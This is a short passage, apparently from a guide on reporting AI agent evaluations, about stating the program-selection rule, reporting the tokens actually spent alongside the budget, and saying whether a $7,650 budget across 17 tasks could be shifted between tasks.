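| Selection rule | The agent chooses one program using held-back training data, and the tester scores it once |

The tokens used need their own line in the report because the budget doesn't show how much the agent spent. If all five runs had stopped after spending $40, the report would contain no evidence about what the agent can do with $450.

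The report should also say whether the agent could move money between tasks. METR notes that giving every task a fixed budget is a different test from setting an average budget that the agent can divide according to difficulty. With $7,650 for all 17 tasks, an agent could spend $50 on an easy task and $2,000 on a hard one. The average would still be $450 per task, but the hard task would have had more than four times its matched budget.
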